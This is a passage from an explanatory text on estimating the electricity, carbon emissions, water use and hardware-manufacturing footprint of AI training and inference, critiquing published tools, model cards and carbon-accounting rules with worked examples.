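Published values for power usage effectiveness vary widely. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of energy estimates for AI services, lists 1.09 as the average for Google's data centres, 1.12 for Microsoft Azure, 1.14 for Amazon Web Services and 1.27 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy use of commercial models, uses 1.45 as the US average. The example run would use 14,231 kWh at Google's figure and 18,931 kWh at the US average.

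Software often uses a default power usage effectiveness (PUE) if the user does not enter one. Miñoza and colleagues' tracker uses 1.1 for a machine without a GPU, 1.2 for a desktop GPU and 1.4 for a data-centre GPU. For a job in one of Google's data centres, the 1.4 default would overstate total electricity use by about 28 per cent.

Even the right operator's PUE may not fit a given job, because it is usually an annual average and often covers many buildings. Cooling takes more electricity in summer than in winter. PUE also depends on load, because some of the overhead is fixed. Suppose the computing equipment in a data centre draws 1,000 kilowatts, and the overhead is a fixed 100 kilowatts plus 10 per cent of the IT load. The PUE is 1.2. If the IT load halves, the overhead falls only to 150 kilowatts and the PUE rises to 1.3. Yet an extra job in that building adds overhead equal to only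 10 per cent of its own IT energy. Multiplying a job's IT energy by the average PUE also assigns it a share of the fixed overhead, which is reasonable for a footprint but does not measure how much electricity cancelling the job would save.

PUE also doesn't measure how efficiently the computers work. The energy used by fans inside a server counts as IT energy, so moving some of the cooling from the building into the servers lowers the PUE without necessarily saving electricity.

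Some researchers multiply GPU electricity use by a single factor to account for the rest of the hardware and the building. Bahi multiplies accelerator-only figures by 1.72, a ratio from Google's measurement of its Gemini assistant. Google's total includes machines kept idle in case of a surge in users, so the factor is probably too high for a training job.

### One workload, three totals

*Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* (Mozafari, 2026) presents a new calculator and compares it with CodeCarbon and Green Algorithms in three scenarios. CodeCarbon counts only the electricity used by the computing equipment. Green Algorithms adds the building's overhead, and Mozafari's calculator is meant to add hardware manufacturing as well. The results are in CO2e, but most of the differences between them come from the energy figures.

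| | Small laboratory | University cluster | Industrial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 A100 for 12 hours | 8 A100s, one month's jobs | 512 A100s for 24 days |
| GPU-hours | 12 | about 1,400 | about 295,000 |
| IT energy | 5 kWh | 1,900 kWh | 52,300 kWh |
| IT energy per GPU-hour | 0.42 kWh | 1.36 kWh | 0.18 kWh |
| CodeCarbon | 0.05 kg | 475 kg | 19.8 tonnes |
| Green Algorithms | 0.06 kg | 520 kg | 22.5 tonnes |
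| Mozafari's calculator | 0.07 kg | 665 kg | 26.8 tonnes |

In each scenario, the widest boundary gives a total 35 to 40 per cent higher than the narrowest. Mozafari concludes that tools can give different totals without any of them being wrong, and that authors should therefore state what they included.

The arithmetic supports the general point, but not the paper's statement that all three of the calculator's totals include both cooling and manufacture. For the university cluster, 1,900 kWh × 0.25 kg per kWh × a PUE of 1.4 gives exactly 665 kg, which leaves nothing for manufacture. The Green Algorithms total of 520 kg implies a PUE of about 1.09, so the difference in PUE explains the whole gap between the two totals. For the small laboratory, the calculator adds 0.02 kg for manufacture to 0.05 kg for electricity, which leaves nothing for cooling. Only the industrial scenario includes both.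 Its PUE of 1.3 adds 30 per cent to the electricity, and manufacture adds another 4 per cent to the emissions.

The energy inputs are more doubtful than the boundaries. All three scenarios use A100s, yet the energy per GPU-hour ranges from 0.18 to 1.36 kWh. Nvidia rates the standard versions of the A100 at no more than 400 watts, so an average draw of 1.36 kilowatts is far too high for a GPU and its share of the host. Idle time might explain it. Eight GPUs provide about 5,760 GPU-hours in a month, and the cluster's jobs used a quarter of them. If the 1,900 kWh is the whole machine's consumption over the month, its average draw was 2.6 kilowatts, which is plausible. But Mozafari does not say so, and a reader who took 1.36 kWh as the energy needed for one GPU-hour of work would overestimate the consumption of every job on the cluster.

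The industrial figure looks too low. Mozafari assumes that the GPUs drew 39.4 per cent of their rated power on average and adds nothing for the host. That percentage would be ordinary for utilisation, but power does not fall in proportion to speed. GPT-3's V100s, for example, still drew 330 watts each, host included, at a fifth of their peak speed.

At the small laboratory's 0.42 kWh per GPU-hour, the cluster's jobs would need about 590 kWh instead of 1,900, and the industrial run about 124,000 kWh instead of 52,300. These corrections, by factors of 3.2 and 2.4, are much larger than the effect of the boundary. Mozafari describes the comparison as a validation of the calculator, but nobody metered the workloads, so it is much weaker evidence than a test like Fischer's.

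### Models behind a paid interface

Many researchers now use commercial models through an API that charges by the token. They cannot see what hardware the model runs on, how many parameters it has or how many other users share the same chip. The bioassay study therefore gives kilowatt-hours for the open models its researchers ran themselves, but only a dollar price for the commercial ones.

McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, propose a shortcut that needs only the number of tokens:

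FLOP = 2 × n × N

energy (kWh) = FLOP ÷ (6.77 × 10¹⁸)

n is the number of active parameters, and N is the total number of tokens in the user's input and the model's output. The 2 is the usual number of operations per parameter per token in inference. For leading commercial models, McGinness and colleagues recommend setting n to 50 billion. This is roughly the number of active parameters in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with similar benchmark scores.

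One example uses a report that an engineer at OpenAI had used 210 billion tokens in a week. The formula gives 2.1 × 10²² operations, or about 3,100 kWh. By coincidence, the example training run needs almost the same number of operations, but it uses 13,056 kWh before cooling.

The formula gives a much lower figure because McGinness and colleagues assume extremely efficient hardware. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed and rated power performs about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour, and they assume a third more. Such a rate is conceivable with 8-bit numbers, but the formula still omits utilisation, the host computer and PUE.

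Ignoring utilisation is especially risky for text generation. A language model can process a user's whole prompt in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must fetch the model's active parameters from memory, and it then performs only about two operations with each. The fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so most of the chip's computing capacity goes unused. Providers reduce this waste by generating text for many users at once, so that each fetch serves all of them, but outsiders do not know how many users are served together. If a chip ran at a tenth of its peak speed, the energy per operation could be up to ten times that at full speed.

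The estimate is proportional to the guess for n, so if a commercial model has 200 billion active parameters, the estimate is too low by a factor of four. Similar benchmark scores are weak evidence of similar size, because training data and methods also affect the scores. McGinness and colleagues offer the formula only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it may not be even that accurate when a model works as an agent.

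A coding agent calls the model many times, and each call includes the whole conversation so far. The provider stores, or caches, the intermediate results so that the same text need not be processed again. This avoids most of the repeated computation, but the chip still has to read the stored results for every new token. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) examined ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Of the 993 million tokens in the main log, 94.8 per cent were cached text reread by the model, and 0.4 per cent were new output.

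The energy estimate for this work depends mainly on how one treats the cached tokens. EcoLogits, a widely used estimator for commercial models, calculates GPU energy from output alone. Vartziotis and colleagues built a model that also charges for reading the cache. McGinness and colleagues' formula can be applied to the same log in two ways, with the cached tokens or without them:

| Method | Treatment of cached tokens | Estimate |
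|---|---|---|
| McGinness and colleagues' formula | Left out | about 0.8 kWh |
| EcoLogits | Left out, along with all other input | about 10 kWh |
| McGinness and colleagues' formula | Same cost as new input | about 15 kWh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues' model | Free | about 37 kWh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues' model | Cost of reading the cache | about 250 kWh |

The highest figure is not necessarily the most accurate. Vartziotis and colleagues' model came within 5 to 27 per cent of measurements on open models, but those tests used 500-token prompts with no cache, while a typical call in the engineer's log had about 153,000 cached tokens. Nobody has checked EcoLogits on such long contexts either. The safest conclusion is that coding agents' electricity use is uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

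Newer methods use the speed of a model's answers to estimate what hardware it runs on. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) combined published speeds with statistical guesses about the hardware to estimate the energy use of 30 models. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) takes a more experimental approach. It times a commercial model on prompts and answers of different lengths, looks for a local set-up whose timings follow the same pattern, and uses the energy measured on that set-up.

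In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group released a larger effort of this kind, CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range). The group ran open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 tests and recorded their speed and power. CLEER matches each commercial model to the open models that perform most like it and uses their measured power curves to estimate its energy per token. The estimate includes the host computer, idle capacity and cooling.

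CLEER uses measurements of many real systems instead of assuming a single size of 50 billion parameters, which is a clear improvement. But speed is an ambiguous sign of energy use. A model may answer quickly because it is small, because it runs on newer chips or because the provider puts few users on each chip, and these cases use different amounts of energy. Only the provider can measure the electricity directly. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) presents the dashboard as a guide to relative energy intensity, which is safer than using it for absolute totals.

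Estimates of the electricity used for short answers from ordinary chatbots have begun to converge. Bahi's database lists 0.34 watt-hours for a typical answer, with a range from 0.16 to 0.99. Estimates for answers that involve long reasoning range from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours, and nine of the ten come from Jegham and colleagues, so they share the same assumptions.

A paper that used a commercial model should therefore give its energy use as a range and name the method. It should also state the exact model version and the numbers of new input, cached and output tokens, including those used by any subagents (helper models to which an agent hands part of its work). Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main log recorded only a tenth of the subagents' tokens. With complete counts, readers can redo the calculation when a provider publishes better figures.

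## Converting electricity to carbon: location-based and market-based figures

Multiplying a data centre's electricity use by the grid's carbon intensity gives the emissions. If the example run takes place on a grid that emits 400 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the calculation is:

15,667 kWh × 400 g/kWh ≈ 6.3 tonnes

The 400-gram factor depends on choices of place, time and method. A company that has bought renewable energy may instead use a much lower factor, or zero.

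### Choosing a grid factor

Location usually matters most, because coal plants emit far more per kilowatt-hour than dams, wind farms or nuclear reactors. *Context Is Not Free* (2026), a study of how to route chatbot queries between data centres, lists average 2024 intensities for 21 countries and areas, ranging from 35 grams per kilowatt-hour in Switzerland to 705 in India. In *Position* (2026), which argues for routine carbon reporting, Chiu estimates that the same 1,000 GPU-hours emit 6 kg in Quebec and 195 kg in Australia.

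The ratio between those two totals, about 30 to 1, depends only on the grids, but the totals themselves also depend on the hardware. If Quebec's electricity emits 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, as in Lacoste and colleagues' list, Chiu's figure works out to 0.3 kWh per GPU-hour. The example run uses 1.02 kWh per GPU-hour, including host computers and cooling, so it would emit over three times as much per GPU-hour in either place.

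National averages can mislead, because one country may contain several grids. GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation Scope 2* (2025), a set of draft rules for company reporting, proposes an order of preference for emission factors that would also suit a research paper. A company would first choose the smallest grid area with good data, then the shortest time interval, and then a consumption-based factor over a production-based one. A production-based factor covers only power stations inside the area, while a consumption-based factor also accounts for imports and exports. Under this order, an annual factor for the local grid is preferable to an hourly factor for the whole country. Companies would have to use the most precise factor that is free, public and from a credible source, but could choose to pay for a better one.

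Carbon intensity also changes during the day. On many grids it falls around midday, when solar output peaks, and rises in the evening. *Aceso* (2026) illustrates this pattern with a week of data from major cloud regions. Grids that run mainly on nuclear or hydroelectric power vary much less. In the 2025 data used in *Context Is Not Free*, the highest intensity in Austria, Belgium, Great Britain and California was 2.7 to 5.9 times the lowest in the same region.

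For an hourly calculation, researchers multiply the electricity used in each hour by the grid's carbon intensity in that hour and add up the results. A long training run draws nearly constant power day and night, so multiplying its total electricity by the grid's mean intensity over the dates of the run gives almost the same answer. An annual average is less accurate because intensity can differ a lot between ten windy days in winter and ten still days in summer. The exact hours matter more for a job that finishes in an afternoon.

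Finally, a factor may cover direct or life-cycle emissions. A direct factor covers only emissions from the power station itself. A life-cycle factor also includes emissions from extracting the fuel and building the plant, so even solar and wind power have a small footprint. In its 2014 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave an efficient gas plant a median of 370 grams per kilowatt-hour for direct emissions and 490 over the life cycle. Comparing one paper's direct figure with another's life-cycle figure could therefore show a gap of about a third that comes only from the choice of factor.

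### Average and marginal emissions

An average factor divides a grid's total emissions by the electricity it supplies. A marginal factor estimates the emissions per extra kilowatt-hour from the power stations that increase their output when demand rises slightly. Suppose that at noon a grid gets half its electricity from solar panels and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The average factor is 200 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the panels are already producing all they can, gas plants must supply the electricity for an extra training job, so the marginal factor is 400 grams per kilowatt-hour.

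The average is the right factor for dividing a grid's emissions among its users. In the example, if every user reported marginal emissions, the total would be twice what the grid emitted. The marginal factor is better for deciding when or where to run a job, because it estimates how the decision would change emissions. But it is harder to verify, since nobody can observe what the grid would have done without the job.

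Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, used marginal factors to study how much researchers could cut emissions by moving their work. They measured the GPU electricity for 11 training jobs, one only partly completed, and calculated what each would have emitted in 16 regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud, using 2020 data at five-minute intervals. Training a small version of BERT on eight V100 GPUs for 36 hours took 37.3 kWh. It would have emitted about 7 kg in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest, and the month made little difference.

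The time of day had a smaller effect. In the central United States, starting a six-hour BERT job at midnight instead of 6 a.m. raised its emissions by up to 8 per cent. Dodge and colleagues also simulated a scheduler that could delay a job by up to 24 hours to find the cleanest start. Averaged over all regions, this cut emissions by about 26 per cent for jobs of under half an hour, but by only 0.5 per cent for an eight-day run on 256 GPUs, which passes through clean and dirty hours whenever it starts. Pausing the long run during dirty hours cut its emissions by about 11 per cent if the run could take twice as long. These savings are upper limits, because the simulation used historical data, which gave the scheduler perfect forecasts.

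Starting a ten-day run like the example at a better hour would therefore do little to reduce its emissions, while moving it from the dirtiest region to the cleanest could cut them by nearly three-quarters. The gap between regions is narrower here than in the comparison of Switzerland and India, partly because the 16 regions were all in North America, Europe and Australia. Marginal factors may also narrow the gap, since even a grid with plenty of hydropower may use gas to meet the last few megawatts of demand.

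### Two totals for the same electricity

Most companies calculate their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 2 covers the generation of the electricity, steam, heat and cooling that a company buys. Under the protocol's 2015 Scope 2 Guidance, companies report two totals. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines the location-based total as the one that uses the average emissions intensity of the grids where the company operates, and the market-based total as the one that uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy.

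This second total has to rely on contracts because electricity from a wind farm mixes with power from every other source on the grid, so nobody can trace it to a particular computer. Regulators and registries therefore issue the owner of a renewable plant one certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, called a renewable energy certificate in the United States and a guarantee of origin in Europe. The owner can sell these certificates separately from the electricity. A company that buys a certificate and retires it, so that nobody else can use it, may count one megawatt-hour of its own consumption as renewable. WattTime (2025), a non-profit that supplies grid emissions data, describes the basic rule as one certificate for every megawatt-hour used.

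A power purchase agreement is a larger commitment. The buyer agrees to pay a set price for a plant's output, often for ten years or more, and usually receives the certificates as well. Developers can use such a contract to borrow money for a plant they have not yet built.

Suppose contracts of this kind cover 80 per cent of the example run's electricity. The laboratory counts that part as zero and charges the remaining 20 per cent at 450 grams:

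15,667 kWh × 0.2 × 450 g/kWh ≈ 1.4 tonnes

The remainder has a higher factor than the grid average of 400 grams because other buyers have already claimed some of the clean electricity. The unclaimed electricity is called the residual mix. If buyers had claimed a ninth of the grid's output, all of it carbon-free, the same emissions would be spread over the other eight-ninths, raising the factor from 400 grams to 450. Using the grid average for the remainder would count some clean electricity twice.

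If contracts cover 100 per cent of the electricity, the market-based total is zero, even though the hardware, the electricity use and the local power stations are unchanged. A university laboratory that rents cloud machines has no such contracts, so it can give a market-based figure only if its provider supplies one.

### The Llama model cards

Meta's Llama models show how far apart the two totals can be. The company publishes a model card, a document describing a model's training and intended uses, with each release. The card for Llama 3.1, from July 2024, covers three models trained on H100 GPUs:

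| Model | GPU-hours | Location-based emissions | Market-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 420 tonnes | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 2,040 tonnes | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 8,930 tonnes | 0 |
| Total | 39.3 million | 11,390 tonnes | 0 |

Meta says its market-based figures are zero because it matches all its electricity use with renewable energy. Chiu uses the location-based figure of 8,930 tonnes in a chart comparing the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, with others such as GPT-3. This is the sensible choice because most of the other published totals also use grid averages. The market-based figure would have placed the model below BERT, which the chart lists at 0.65 tonnes.

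The card gives more than most papers do, but it omits the electricity total and the grid factor. At the card's listed rating of 700 watts per GPU, training the largest model would have used about 21,600 megawatt-hours, and the published emissions imply a grid factor of 414 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the run instead used 1.02 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, like the example run, the factor would be only 284 grams. A reader can't tell whether Meta trained the model on a fairly clean grid or counted only part of the electricity.

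The gap also appears in company-wide accounts. *Measuring and Standardizing AI's Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* (Jhaveri and Palat, 2025), a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, cites an analysis of Meta's data centres in 2022. The market-based total was 273 tonnes, while the location-based total was over 3.8 million tonnes. The memo gives the difference as 19,000-fold, but the ratio of these figures is about 14,000. Market-based accounting has not kept Meta on course for its wider climate target. *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company was reconsidering the target.

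### The dispute over market-based figures

Critics argue that market-based totals hide physical emissions. Under current practice, a company can match its consumption with clean energy purchases over a whole year, so solar power from a June afternoon may cover a data centre's use on a December night. The solar farm may also be too far away to supply the data centre. Jhaveri and Palat object that companies use purchased credits to claim carbon neutrality without reporting emissions from the grids they rely on. Dodge and colleagues similarly write, about choosing where to run a job, that "purchasing clean energy is not the same as consuming clean energy".

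Defenders reply that market-based accounting was never meant to trace physical electricity. Many respondents to GHG Protocol's consultation held that it already describes accurately what a company has bought. They value it because it rewards companies for buying clean power. A company can't rebuild its local grid, but it can pay for clean power elsewhere, and it has less reason to do so if its reported emissions stay the same. Defenders also fear that stricter rules would make clean energy claims so expensive that many companies would stop buying.

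The two sides disagree mainly about whether the purchases lead to new clean generation. A certificate from a dam that has run for fifty years probably adds none, because the dam would have run anyway. A long-term contract that allows a developer to build a wind farm may add a great deal. Yet a kilowatt-hour from either source lowers the buyer's market-based total by the same amount, so that total isn't evidence of new clean supply unless the company also describes its contracts. The location-based total has the opposite weakness, because the buyer of the wind farm's output gets no more credit than any other user of that grid.

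For research papers, the location-based figure is the better main figure because readers usually want to compare models or methods, and the provider's energy contracts are unrelated to either. A market-based figure is useful as a second number, with a sentence about what the provider bought.

### The revision of the Scope 2 rules

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol began revising the guidance in 2022 and held a public consultation from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026. The draft kept both totals but proposed two new conditions for the market-based one. Hourly matching would require a large company to have certificates from the same hour in which it used the electricity. Deliverability would require the generating plant to be on a grid that could plausibly supply the company.

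Hourly matching could change the example run's figure considerably. The run draws about 65 kilowatts continuously. Suppose its contracts are all with a solar farm that generates for nine hours a day. To cover 80 per cent of the run's electricity, the farm has to supply about 139 kilowatts during those hours, more than twice what the run needs. Annual matching counts the surplus towards the night, but under hourly matching the farm covers only nine hours in 24, or 37.5 per cent of the electricity. At 450 grams per kilowatt-hour for the remainder, the market-based total rises from 1.4 tonnes to 4.4.

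The draft would also tighten the rules for electricity that no contract covers. Companies may currently use the grid average if no residual mix figure exists, but the draft would require a factor for fossil fuels alone, which would remove an incentive to leave the data unpublished. To limit the cost, the draft would exempt smaller companies from hourly matching and might allow existing long-term contracts to stay under the old rules. Companies without hourly meters could estimate their hourly use from typical patterns. One permitted option is a flat average over all hours, which would suit a steady training run.

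GHG Protocol's Scope 2 consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, 62 per cent of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. According to Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul*, only 22 per cent of all respondents and 12 per cent of businesses strongly favoured hourly matching. The most common objections were that it would discourage clean energy purchases, that the data and audits would be a burden, and that it should be optional. Non-profit and academic respondents were split about evenly. The figures measure opposition among the organisations that would bear the cost, and GHG Protocol had said beforehand that the consultation was not a vote.

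Supporters of the stricter rules accept that these rules would make it harder to report total emissions of zero. In an open letter of June 2026, the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, calls this "a strength rather than a defect" and argues that harder targets would make reported progress more credible (CATF, 2026). The group proposes that companies report other climate efforts separately.

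The protocol's Independent Standards Board discussed the feedback in July 2026. *Independent Standard Board* (GHG Protocol, 2026), the minutes of that discussion, describes two theories of how purchases cut emissions. The "Three Pillars" theory holds that contracts help most when they support new plants that generate at the same time and place as the buyer's consumption. The "Market Expansion" theory holds that simple annual matching across wide areas attracts more buyers, and therefore more money. In an informal poll, a large majority of the board supported developing a separate market-based metric for each theory, with different claims allowed under each. The board has not yet decided whether either metric would be compulsory.

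GHG Protocol (2026) plans to hold another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish the final version in the fourth quarter of 2028, as part of a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. Until then, the 2015 guidance remains in force. *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard* (Worland, October 2026) describes executives who become guarded or silent when the subject comes up.

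Some organisations are already moving towards hourly data. The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. But Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that the initiative's new rules will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. Google already tracks its clean energy with hourly certificates, as Stauffer (2026) explains in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*. A paper that gives a market-based figure should state whether the matching was annual or hourly, because both kinds of figure will be in use for years.

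### Offsets

A carbon offset is a payment for cutting or removing emissions somewhere else, for example by planting trees. Unlike an energy certificate, it has nothing to do with the electricity the buyer used. The size of the claimed reduction depends on a guess about what would have happened without the payment. If the landowner would have planted the trees anyway, the offset represents no reduction.

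Earlier Llama releases relied on offsets. The 2023 card for Llama 2 gives total training emissions of 539 tonnes and states that Meta's sustainability programme offset all of them. Because the card gives the figure before offsets, readers who doubt the offsets can ignore them. If Meta had printed only the net figure, the card would have shown zero, like the market-based column for Llama 3.1, but for a different reason.

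Offsets belong on a separate line. While companies wait for the new standard, GHG Protocol likewise advises them to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another.

### Figures that others can recompute

Chiu recommends that papers report five items: total energy, emissions, grid carbon intensity, PUE and the region where the computing took place. A paper should also state what kind of grid factor it used and where the factor came from. For the example run, the statement could read:

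> Training used 15,667 kWh of electricity (13,056 kWh of IT energy at a PUE of 1.2). The local grid averaged 400 g CO2e/kWh during the run (consumption-based average, direct emissions only), which gives location-based emissions of 6.3 t CO2e. Renewable energy contracts, matched annually, covered 80% of the electricity. Market-based emissions were 1.4 t CO2e, using a residual mix of 450 g CO2e/kWh for the remainder. Neither figure includes offsets or hardware manufacture.

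A real statement would also name the grid zone, the dates and the source of each factor.

With this information, readers can compare runs from different places by applying one reference intensity to all of them. Chiu proposes this reference-grid normalisation partly out of fairness to researchers on carbon-heavy grids. The calculation replaces the local factor with a shared one:

reference emissions (kg) = facility electricity (kWh) × reference intensity (g/kWh) ÷ 1,000

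Suppose a second laboratory, in Quebec, trains an equivalent model with less efficient software and uses twice as much electricity. With a reference intensity of 500 grams, the comparison is:

| | Example run | Less efficient run in Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Facility electricity | 15,667 kWh | 31,334 kWh |
| Local grid intensity | 400 g/kWh | 20 g/kWh |
| Location-based emissions | 6.3 tonnes | 0.6 tonnes |
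| Emissions on the reference grid | 7.8 tonnes | 15.7 tonnes |

The Quebec run did emit less, and its location-based figure correctly records that. The reference figure shows that the Quebec method would emit twice as much as the other laboratory's if both used the same grid. The choice of 500 grams doesn't affect the ranking, because the reference figure is the electricity total multiplied by a constant.

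If a paper omits its electricity use but reports its location-based emissions and grid factor, readers can divide the emissions by that factor to recover the electricity use, then multiply by a reference grid's intensity to get comparable emissions. They can't do this with a market-based total of zero, because the total would be zero whether the run used ten kilowatt-hours or ten million.

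## Water and hardware manufacture

Researchers can estimate the water a training run uses from the same electricity totals they use to calculate its operational emissions. For embodied emissions, they instead need to know how much carbon was emitted in making each machine and how many hours the machine will run before it is retired.

### Water for cooling and for electricity

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, and many data centres remove it by evaporating water in a cooling tower. Each litre that evaporates carries away about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a site that relied on evaporation alone would need roughly 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Many sites average less because they use cool outside air for part of the year.

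Water withdrawal is all the water a site takes from rivers, aquifers or the public supply. Water consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates. A cooling tower always withdraws more than it consumes, because operators must drain some water before minerals build up. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) puts the share that evaporates at about 80 per cent when the water quality is good. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay withdraws 3,000 cubic metres a year, of which only half evaporates.

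The gap is much wider at power stations, many of which take in river water for cooling and return most of it. On average, US power stations withdraw 43.8 litres and consume 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. Reporting withdrawal as consumption can inflate a total more than tenfold. Li and colleagues project that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027 but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), which proposes a water-aware framework for AI, gives the withdrawal range as AI's "water footprint", a term that normally means consumption.

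Li and colleagues' formula for consumption adds the water for cooling to the water for generating electricity:

water (litres) = IT energy × WUE + facility energy × water intensity of the grid

WUE applies to IT energy because operators define it that way. The grid's water intensity, in litres consumed per kilowatt-hour generated, applies to the facility's whole electricity use, because power stations also supply the cooling equipment. With a WUE of 1.0, which is Google's worldwide average, and a grid that consumes 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, the example run comes to:

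on site: 13,056 kWh × 1.0 L/kWh = 13,056 litres

off site: 15,667 kWh × 3 L/kWh ≈ 47,000 litres

Almost four-fifths of the water evaporates away from the data centre. A paper that reports only cooling water would leave that part out.

Li and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 used about 0.7 million litres of water on site and 4.7 million off site, based on average values for Microsoft's US data centres. They treated the run's 1,287 megawatt-hours as IT energy, although that figure already includes the data centre's overhead. Correcting this lowers the total from 5.4 million litres to about 4.9 million. The total depends far more on the data centre's location, which is unknown. Across the Microsoft sites they considered, it ranges from 2.3 million litres in Ireland to 15.3 million in Washington state.

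### Why litres are hard to compare

Generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity consumes 9.5 litres of water in Washington and 1.3 in Texas. Most of Washington's electricity comes from dams, and Li and colleagues' figures include the extra evaporation from their reservoirs. The example run would consume about 149,000 litres off site in Washington and 20,000 in Texas, even though Washington's grid emits much less carbon. Moving a job to lower-carbon electricity can therefore increase its water use.

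Timing can create the same conflict, because on grids with a lot of solar power, the cleanest hours are often hot ones, when cooling needs more water. In a five-day sample from Virginia, Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between the grid's carbon intensity and its water intensity. But wind turbines and solar panels need very little water to run, so a grid that replaces coal plants with them can cut both its carbon and water intensity.

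Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, evaporate no water but usually need more electricity. Li and colleagues warn that generating that extra electricity could worsen overall water stress. If dry cooling raised the example run's PUE from 1.2 to 1.3, it would save 13,056 litres of water on site but use about 3,900 more litres at power stations and add 520 kg of CO2e. Total water use would rise only if the PUE exceeded about 1.53, or 1.31 on Washington's grid.

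A litre of water also matters more in a dry region, where less remains for households, farms and rivers, so some studies weight each litre by local scarcity. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites US figures in which the West and Southwest have about 20 per cent of the servers but account for about 70 per cent of the industry's scarcity-weighted footprint. An average server there therefore has about nine times the weighted footprint of one elsewhere.

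Weighted litres differ from physical litres, and the national weighted total in those figures, 1.29 billion cubic metres, is more than double the volume actually consumed. A paper should give physical litres first and name the region, so that readers can apply their own weighting. It should also report on-site and off-site water separately, since the power stations may draw on a different river from the data centre.

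Researchers often lack a local value for WUE because fewer than a third of data-centre operators measure it, according to the same paper. Published estimates of the water intensity of electricity also differ. Li and colleagues use a US average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour but cite a government-backed report that gives 4.35. Using the higher figure would raise the off-site total by 39 per cent.

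### Sharing out the emissions from manufacture

To assign part of a chip's embodied emissions to a training run, researchers spread them over all the hours the chip will work:

embodied emissions = emissions per GPU × GPU-hours ÷ hours of use over the GPU's lifetime

Suppose that manufacture emits 250 kg for each GPU in the example run, including its share of the server, and that each GPU works for 35,040 hours, or four years without a break:

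250 kg × 15,360 ÷ 35,040 ≈ 110 kg

This adds less than 2 per cent to the run's location-based emissions of 6.3 tonnes.

The number of hours the GPUs will run is a guess, and the run's share of manufacturing emissions is sensitive to it. If the GPUs ran for six years without a break, the share would fall to 73 kg. If they lasted four years but were idle half the time, it would rise to 219 kg. Some calculations divide by calendar hours even when a machine is often idle, which leaves part of the manufacturing emissions unassigned to any job.

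Hardware's share of emissions grows as electricity becomes cleaner. On a grid that emits 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, the example run's electricity would cause 313 kg of emissions, and the 110 kg from hardware would be 26 per cent of the total. If the electricity's market-based emissions were zero, hardware would account for the whole total.

Manufacturing hardware also uses water, which Li and colleagues divide over the machine's lifetime in the same way. They left this water out of their GPT-3 estimate because they lacked public data, although the amount may be large. Apple, for example, attributes 99 per cent of its water footprint to its supply chain.

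### From a placeholder to measured hardware

Early estimates relied on little data. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, assessed an open model that an international research collaboration trained on Jean Zay. Nvidia had not published a footprint for the A100, so they used 150 kg per GPU, a figure the original source had called arbitrary. They added 2,500 kg for each eight-GPU server, the figure for a similar machine. They assumed the hardware would last six years and be in use 85 per cent of the time, which gives about 44,700 hours of use.

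Luccioni and colleagues estimated that BLOOM's 1.08 million GPU-hours accounted for 11.2 tonnes of embodied emissions, two-thirds of them from the servers. That was 22 per cent of the 50.5-tonne total, which assumed a French grid emitting 57 grams per kilowatt-hour. The paper that introduced the model, *BLOOM* (2022), used nearly the same hardware figure but put its share at 14 per cent, because it attributed 45 tonnes to idle equipment rather than 14.6.

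Even the lower total probably includes some electricity twice. Luccioni and colleagues calculated the GPUs' energy from their rated power, which already includes their idle draw, then added the cluster's idle consumption. Their measurement of the whole system, 200 kilowatts over 118 days, implies about 568 megawatt-hours instead of 690. With that correction, hardware manufacture accounts for about 26 per cent of the total.

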